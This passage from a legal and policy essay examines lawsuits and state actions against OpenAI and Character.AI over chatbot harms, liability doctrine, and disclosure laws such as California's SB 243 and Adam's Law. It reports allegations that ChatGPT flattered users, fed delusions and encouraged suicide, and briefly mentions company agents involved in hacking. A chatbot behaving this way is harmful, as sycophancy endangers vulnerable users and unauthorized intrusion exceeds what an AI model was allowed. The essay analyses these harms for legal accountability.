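Some of the adults who are suing had been diagnosed with a serious mental illness before they used ChatGPT. John Jacquez, whose case is among the first twelve, alleges that he had managed his schizoaffective disorder for years before ChatGPT fed his delusions. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a disabled man with bipolar disorder sued in San Francisco in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* appears to describe the same suit, and reports the plaintiff's claim that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them.

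An earlier diagnosis does not excuse OpenAI if its wrongful conduct made the person worse, but the plaintiff may find that hard to prove. Suppose heavy use of a sycophantic chatbot raises the yearly risk of a severe episode from 30% to 45% for people with a diagnosis, and from 1 in 4,000 to 4 in 4,000 for everyone else.

| | Earlier diagnosis | No earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.5 | 4 |
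| Extra episodes per 4,000 heavy users | 600 | 3 |
| Share of episodes that the chatbot caused | 33% | 75% |

In this example, the chatbot does 200 times as much harm to people with a diagnosis, but only people without one could use these group figures to show that it more likely than not caused their episode. A judge who relied on such figures alone would reject claims from the people the product endangers most.

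Plaintiffs with a diagnosis have other evidence. Medical records can show how often a person was hospitalised before using ChatGPT, and the chat logs are dated. If someone had been stable for years and became deluded only after a chatbot began to endorse an idea, that sequence supports the claim. A change of medication in the same month would weaken the claim.

The claim that OpenAI should have warned such users may be stronger. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. According to the National Institute of Mental Health, about 2.8% of American adults have bipolar disorder in a given year, so if ChatGPT's users were typical, about 1.9 million of them had it. That may be enough people to require a warning, as it can be with a common food allergy. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that OpenAI knew or should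 have known of the danger by spring 2025, when doctors had published little more than hypotheses about it.

### The states sue

In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, and in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share outside lawyers and long identical passages. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

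They mainly allege that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app, and its promise, which they say it broke, to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents, and several suits cite the company's admissions about an incident in which its agents were involved in hacking.

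OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were better than those of many competitors and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, not just OpenAI.

The suits came less than two months after Meta settled with the states, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also links the two events. As in the tobacco and Meta cases, the plaintiffs are states, so the company cannot blame a plaintiff's illness or childhood. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that OpenAI misled consumers, and may not need to prove that ChatGPT made any particular person ill.

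OpenAI has a better answer to the charge of deception than the tobacco companies had, because it has disclosed some of its own failures. It explained how the April 2025 update became sycophantic and estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent. The states can reply that few parents read technical posts, and that those posts do not correct an age rating in an app store. OpenAI may also argue that words such as "trustworthy" are too vague to mislead anyone, but that defence would not cover a specific claim about testing or age.

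### Where the law stands

Judges have decided little about liability so far, and none of their rulings followed a trial.

| Issue | Ruling so far | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Product or service | Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design | Whether ChatGPT is a product under California law |
| Duty | Conway held that Garcia had alleged a foreseeable risk within the defendants' control | What OpenAI owes to users and to people they attack |
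| Defect | Conway let the claim continue | Whether a safer chatbot was feasible, and at what cost |
| Causation | None on the evidence | Whether a suicide or an earlier illness defeats a claim |
| Misuse | None | Whether OpenAI should have expected users to break its terms |
| Speech | Conway declined to call the output speech at that stage | Whether the First Amendment protects it |

OpenAI's lawyers describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Kuhl accepted that argument for social media platforms, so K.G.M. had to prove negligence. But Kuhl's ruling does not bind the judge in San Francisco. ChatGPT also differs from Instagram, where users write most of the posts, because OpenAI trains the model that writes ChatGPT's replies.

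An older case could help either side. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product. A person who asks ChatGPT whether a mushroom is edible is using it much like the encyclopedia. The comparison is weaker when the complaint is that ChatGPT remembers a user's secrets and keeps him talking, which a book cannot do.

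The label also affects what evidence the jury may hear. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule against using later safety improvements as evidence does not apply to strict liability claims. If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs could tell the jury that OpenAI later added parental controls, and that in the company's own tests a new model handled psychosis and mania far better than its predecessor. In a negligence suit, a judge would generally exclude such evidence if the plaintiffs offered it to prove fault.

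The plaintiffs may still struggle to identify the defect. An engineer can point to a rigid steering shaft in a car, but Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative system chooses one word over another. A plaintiff may not have to explain each word, however. If OpenAI's software detected that a user was in danger, the alleged defect could be that the product continued the conversation, and a rule that ended it would be a feasible alternative. A jury applying the risk-benefit test would have to consider that ending the conversation might itself harm some users who have nobody else to talk to.

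### Duties to strangers

OpenAI's duty is hardest to establish when the victim never used ChatGPT. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The judges who rejected the suits over Doom similarly reasoned that a game maker could not have foreseen the violence. Those judges had no evidence that the companies knew what Michael Carneal was thinking, whereas a chatbot company may have a written record of a user's plans.

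In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty arises from the relationship between therapist and patient. Plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT takes on a similar role, and Lyons accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. OpenAI can reply that no professional assessed the user, and that a duty to report threats would require mass monitoring of private conversations and produce many false alarms.

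A judge may be more willing to act once a company has received a specific warning. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked for about three weeks, until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order does not establish that OpenAI owed her damages.

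### Encouraging suicide and free speech

Four of the first eight suits rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. If a company broke that law, the plaintiffs could use the violation as evidence of negligence. The claim would also help them argue causation, since the law is meant to prevent such deaths. Intent is hard to prove, however, because ChatGPT cannot commit a crime. The plaintiffs need to show that OpenAI or its employees had the necessary intent, and launching a product too early does not establish that they wanted someone to die.

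Courts disagree about how far free speech protects people who encourage suicide. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, in the case of a former nurse who had sought out suicidal people online. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend, by phone and text, to go through with his suicide. If a judge decides that ChatGPT's replies are speech, these cases suggest that practical help with a suicide plan would receive less protection than sympathetic words.

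Scholars also disagree about whether the replies are speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects them, because both the company and its users have rights at stake. Peter Salib answers in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no human is expressing the ideas in a reply that a model composes. His argument is strongest when the company neither foresaw nor wanted the reply. OpenAI would presumably say this about a message that encouraged suicide, and it might then have to defend the message as speech while denying that it meant to communicate it.

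OpenAI could have to wait to appeal over Section 230 in Lyons's case. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), which required Meta to wait, would apply there but not in the state proceeding.

### The autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes another possible defence, that nobody chose what the AI wrote. In a suit over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

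AB 316 bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but a defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still blame other people under comparative fault. OpenAI could not argue that ChatGPT decided by itself to encourage Adam Raine, but it could argue that he would have died anyway or that his misuse was unforeseeable. It has made both of these arguments. The law therefore does not affect the user-pathology explanation. Most of the harm in the first suits occurred before 2026, so the parties may dispute whether the law applies to those cases.

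AB 316 may be more useful in suits over AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. A company whose agent breaks into a computer system has more reason to say that nobody told the agent to do it.

### For and against strict liability

Catherine Sharkey argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that courts should apply product liability to AI, using medical products as a model. AI systems change after launch, so approval beforehand cannot settle whether they are safe. Lawsuits uncover information about injuries that regulators can then use. The history of duodenoscopes gives this argument some support, since a lawsuit made public internal emails about cleaning the Olympus device.

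Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where he proposes treating the development of certain advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts already treat blasting with explosives. A developer would then pay for the harm even if its product had no defect and it had taken every reasonable precaution. Weil is mainly concerned with disasters, and courts may not consider a conversation with a chatbot abnormally dangerous. Even under this rule, plaintiffs would need to prove that the product caused the harm, so OpenAI could still cite a user's earlier illness.

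Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) offers an economic argument for strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care does not pay for the injuries that remain, so it has too little reason to consider whether to offer a risky feature at all. Suppose a companion mode earns a company $40 million a year but causes $50 million of harm a year despite every reasonable precaution. The company would keep the feature under negligence, but if it had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $10 million a year and drop it.

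Whether dropping the feature is good for society depends on how much the users who are not hurt gain from it. If they get $5 million more in value than they pay, the total benefit is $45 million, which is less than the harm. If they get $30 million more, the total is $70 million, and the stricter rule would remove a feature that does more good than harm. This objection applies especially to chatbots, because many people use them for free and the company collects little of the value they receive.

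Goldman objects to *Garcia* because strict liability could reach too many companies. He argues that if a company that supplies a model is liable for every app built on it, the company may stop letting other developers use the model, which would leave the market to a few large firms. Shavell himself later came to doubt product liability for widely sold goods. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), he and Mitchell Polinsky argued that market pressure and regulation already encourage makers to be safe, so the lawsuits may cost more than they are worth. That argument was weak for GPT-4o because no American regulator had to approve the model before launch and users had little way to judge its safety.

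In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi favours negligence because it focuses on the people who build AI and the care they take, while other approaches focus on the technology. Negligence also avoids the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product. But it requires plaintiffs to find out what happened inside the company, and the families suing OpenAI expect to question at least 20 of its staff under oath for the first eight cases.

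## What chatbot companies must disclose, and to whom

The families suing OpenAI can demand its internal records, but most people who use a chatbot will never sue. They and their doctors depend on other disclosures to learn about its dangers. A company may also have to warn users, report incidents to regulators or publish test results. As of December 2026, the public cannot learn from any of these disclosures how many people a chatbot may have harmed.

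### Warnings to users

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

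New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The table compares the two laws, using the New York text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If users would otherwise be misled; for known minors, always, with a reminder every three hours | For all users, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours |
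| Referral to a crisis service | Required | Required |
| Yearly report | From July 2027 | None |
| Who can sue under the law | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Amount | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day |

It is unclear whether either law covers ChatGPT. New York's definition covers only chatbots that ask unprompted questions about emotions, and it excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 contrasted ChatGPT with apps marketed as companions. But *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company markets it.

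The notices correct only the belief that a chatbot is human. A user who believes he has woken a conscious machine already agrees that it is not human, so the reminder does not contradict his delusion. A notice every three hours also reaches only very heavy users. The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day and would never have seen one. Eugene Torres could have seen five during a 16-hour day.

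Some critics worry that warnings shift blame back to the user. Cigarette labels partly did this, because the federal labelling law blocked certain failure-to-warn claims. SB 243 guards against a similar result with a clause that preserves an operator's duties under other laws. A company can still show jurors its notice and argue that the user knew the risk. That argument is weak if the notice said only that the chatbot was not human, because that does not describe a danger.

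Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That duty has the same limitation.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a stricter law for children, SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported it. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, operators that admit children must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day and stop the chatbot from using past conversations in new ones. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be sentient, excessively flattering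 a child or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

These rules change the product, so they do not depend on a child reading a warning. They would not have protected the adults in the delusion cases, though an operator that does not check users' ages must apply them to everyone.

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements do not start until 1 July. As written, the law leaves six months in which California does not require the three-hourly reminder for minors.

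Eichen and Leong report that California's proposed regulations would let operators check users' ages with facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether a user is a minor. Self-declared ages and age limits in terms of service would not be enough. If the state adopts that standard, a company may find it harder to argue in a lawsuit, as OpenAI did about Adam Raine, that a teenager misused the product by ignoring its age rules.

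*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) objects that many chatbot bills copy ineffective social media rules such as age verification. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills by August 2026, and Ambrose fears a patchwork of state laws that companies would struggle to follow and that would not protect children. The paper instead favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Adam's Law includes versions of all three, so the disagreement is mainly about age checks and whether each state should write its own rules.

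### Why chatbots are outside the FDA's reporting system

The maker of a drug pump must tell the FDA about a death its pump may have caused. OpenAI has no such duty when a ChatGPT user dies, because a product counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defined digital mental-health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools.

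Suppose two companies sell nearly identical chatbots. One advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression, so it must meet the FDA's device rules and report deaths. The other calls its chatbot a general assistant and makes no medical claims, so it can stay outside the reporting system. It is reasonable to limit the FDA to products with a medical purpose, since people also use diaries and search engines when they are depressed. But the second company may have to report less even if more vulnerable people use its chatbot as a therapist.

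The FDA does not regulate most AI mental-health tools, according to *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* (Becker's Behavioral Health). In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page published by a mental-health app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorised AI-enabled devices in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition among them. Doctors can search MAUDE, the FDA's incomplete public database, for reports about a drug pump, but they have no comparable database for ChatGPT.

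In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious its mistakes could be. But the Chamber, a business lobby, also asked the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition. Under that approach, stricter monitoring of devices would not change the rules for general chatbots.

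California's Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a device. This makes it harder for a company to offer children something close to therapy while avoiding the FDA's device rules.

### California's count of referrals

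From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service during the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users, and the office will publish data from them.

Legislators had considered requiring more informative numbers. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself. A California Assembly analysis from July 2025 also described regular independent audits with published summaries. The final law dropped both counts and the audits. It still requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but companies do not have to report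 the measurements.

A count of referrals can make a safer chatbot look more dangerous. The companies and figures here are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations with one referral | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Conversations without a referral | 8,000 | 1,000 |

The public would see only the middle row, where company B has 4.5 times as many referrals as company A. A reader might conclude that B's chatbot caused more crises, when it was only better at responding to them.

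The count also leaves out what happens after a referral. It would include the more than 100 referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine, but the report would not include his death or any message that allegedly encouraged it. In this respect, OpenAI's voluntary 2025 estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning were more useful than the number California will require.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

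The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including a death or serious harm to a person's health. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or marks exams, but not ordinary chatbots. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules, but a delay would not affect that exclusion.

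Article 55 is more relevant to ChatGPT because it covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the act classes as carrying systemic risk. Their providers must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

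Article 73 and the code of practice both rely on the company to judge whether its chatbot contributed to a harm. Under Article 73, the duty to report begins once the provider establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that attributes a suicide to the user's earlier illness may therefore conclude that it need not report the death. American device rules make this harder, because they also require reports of deaths that involve user error. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

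A separate California law, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. Legislators wrote it mainly for catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control over an AI system. A suicide after months of conversation would be hard to fit into the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The FTC's questions

American regulators can also demand information directly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Each had 45 days to answer, and a company official had to swear to the answers.

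The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) demands far more detail than SB 243. The commission asked how each company had tested its chatbot for harm before and after launch, which safeguards it had considered, and why it had rejected any of them. It also required monthly complaint counts by topic and age group, documents in which employees had raised concerns, and all research on possible links between the chatbot and any "negative impact", a term that covers harm from excessive use or design as well as from particular replies. Research includes experiments that compare versions of a product, so if OpenAI had ever compared users' health on two versions of ChatGPT, it would have had to hand over the results.

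The public may see little of this, because the FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The FTC announced the inquiry as a wide-ranging study without a specific law enforcement purpose, and such studies can be slow. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and published its staff's findings in September 2024.

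CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported a newer FTC inquiry on 30 September. An investigation can lead more directly than a study to a case against a company, but companies' answers in investigations are usually confidential too.

### Test results that companies choose to publish

When AI companies release new models, they publish "system cards" describing how they tested them. OpenAI added tests for mental-health emergencies and emotional reliance to its system cards with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. No American law requires it to publish these results. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but the law does not count one user's psychosis as a catastrophic risk.

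Anthropic published unusually detailed results in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025). The company tested how its Claude models responded to messages about suicide and self-harm, first one message at a time and then in longer conversations. In a third test, the newer models had to continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had handled, with the older models' mistakes left in.

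| Share of appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Longer simulated conversations | 56% | 86% |
| Continuations of older real conversations | 36% | 70% |

The newer model did much better, but the scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. A company that published only the first row could describe either model as almost perfect. Even at a 1.4% failure rate, a conversation with 50 risky messages would have about a 51% chance of at least one bad response (1 − 0.986⁵⁰) if failures were independent. They probably are not, because a model that has agreed with a user once may be more likely to agree again.

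Outside researchers can test a public model with their own conversations, as some have done by simulating patients, but they cannot see how often real users have similar conversations or how those users fare afterwards. They usually cannot check a company's private test questions and grading, or learn whether it tested an alternative that did better. A company can also change its tests from one model to the next, which makes its scores hard to compare over time.

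Adam's Law will require operators that admit children to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Operators must describe their tests and, if they used only public benchmarks, justify not running others. An independent auditor must check compliance by January 2029 for existing chatbots, and generally every two years after that.

The public will see only part of the results. The operator must publish a child safety policy with a "high-level description" of its measures and a similarly general summary of each audit, but not its risk assessment. California's attorney general receives a fuller summary and can request the whole report "for cause", but any report obtained is confidential. The auditor overseeing Meta's settlement, by comparison, can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

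Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are also exempt from the audits until 2032. The exemption spares small companies a large expense, but a companion app with little revenue can still have very attached users. The number of vulnerable users would be a better guide than revenue to whether an app needs an audit.

### Evidence for American courts

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial. This process, called discovery, can produce internal emails and rejected safety proposals that no company would put in a system card. But judges often let companies keep such material confidential unless someone uses it in open court, and a settlement like Megan Garcia's can end the case before that happens.

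Adam's Law will require operators to preserve some of this evidence. An operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, or if it has warned a parent of an imminent danger. But this duty may not arise if nobody tells the operator about a death and it never warned a parent. The law does not prevent parents from using California's privacy law to request a child's data.

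Families will be able to sue over some breaches of the law but not others. For example, a child who suffers actual harm can recover damages if the operator lacked the required crisis protocol or failed to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery. Emotional harm qualifies only if the distress is serious. This right to sue does not cover an operator's failure to carry out its risk assessment or its publication of a misleading safety policy. Only public prosecutors can sue over those failures, for up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost the operator up to $50 million.

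### The new European liability rules

Injured Europeans have usually had less access to company documents than injured Americans. The EU's new Product Liability Directive should reduce that difference. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member countries to write it into national law.

The directive settles two questions still open in the American chatbot suits. Article 4 counts software as a product, and Article 6 allows compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user does not have to prove that the company was careless. Liability for a chatbot's words is still open to dispute, because the directive's introductory recitals distinguish software from information, such as the content of an e-book. A company could argue that a harmful reply is only information. The user could answer that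 the defect lies in the software that generated it, and that the recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers.

Suppose that in 2027 a student in Denmark uses a chatbot released that year and develops delusions, like the student whose case Danish psychiatrists published. He could try to prove his claim as follows.

| Step | What the student needs | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 9) | Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as his chat log and a psychiatrist's report | The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence |
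| Defect (Article 10) | Proof that the company did not obey the order, or that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The court presumes that the chatbot was defective |
| Cause (Article 10) | Proof that the chatbot was defective and that his illness is typical of such a defect | The court presumes that the defect caused the illness |

If technical or scientific complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the student to prove his case, he may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. This could matter a great deal in a chatbot case, since even the developer cannot fully explain why a model produced a particular reply.

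The company can rebut each presumption. It might show that the student's delusions began before he opened the app, or that he had stopped sleeping for another reason. It can also ask the court to order him to disclose evidence, which could include his medical records. If his own fault contributed to the harm, the court may reduce or refuse compensation. The company can therefore still argue that the user's pathology explains the harm, but in some cases it will have to prove it.

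A chatbot version already on the market before the directive's starting date remains under the old rules, although a user might argue that a major update made it a new product. Courts must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, so a user will not automatically receive all of a company's tests.

### Private conversations

More disclosure can harm the users it should protect, because they tell chatbots about illnesses, abuse and suicidal thoughts that they may have told nobody else. Keeping these conversations also creates a risk that they will be sold. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on a blog critical of chatbots, Brinsa wrote that a bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy had offered $10 million for assets that included users' chat histories. According to Brinsa, the deal depended on transferring the records without asking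 users again.

Reports to a regulator do not need to include conversations. SB 243 prohibits personal information in the yearly reports, and the FTC asked for complaints with identifying details removed. An operator could add the number of known deaths and serious injuries to such reports without naming anyone, although a family might still be identifiable if the numbers are very small.

Telling parents is harder to reconcile with privacy. Lecher reported that Adam's Law would require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm. But when the threat is credible and imminent, the text lets operators either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. They should not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. This exception is reasonable for a child who fears violence at home, but a company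 may struggle to recognise such a child from a chat.

The alerts may not be reliable either. Brinsa also described a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result is a reason to ask companies how many alerts they miss as well as how many they send. Age checks can create a separate record of who uses a chatbot, but companies have also been penalized for lacking adequate ones. According to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), Italy fined the company behind Replika, a companion app, €5 million, partly over inadequate age verification.

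### The risk of knowing

Companies also have a legal reason not to look for harm. A company's own study linking its chatbot to delusions can become evidence in a failure-to-warn case, as Meta's internal research did in the social media suits. A company that never studies its users' health has no such results to give the FTC or a jury.

The law only partly removes this incentive. A plaintiff can still argue that the company should have known about the risk. The European directive goes further by excusing a company for a defect it didn't discover only if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have revealed it. This test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to investigate. Adam's Law requires risk assessments but leaves operators considerable freedom to choose the tests.

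None of these rules expressly requires a company to compare the health of users who receive different versions of a chatbot. Lawmakers could encourage such studies by restricting the use of their results in lawsuits, much as Rule 407 restricts evidence of later safety improvements. But injured users could then lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew.
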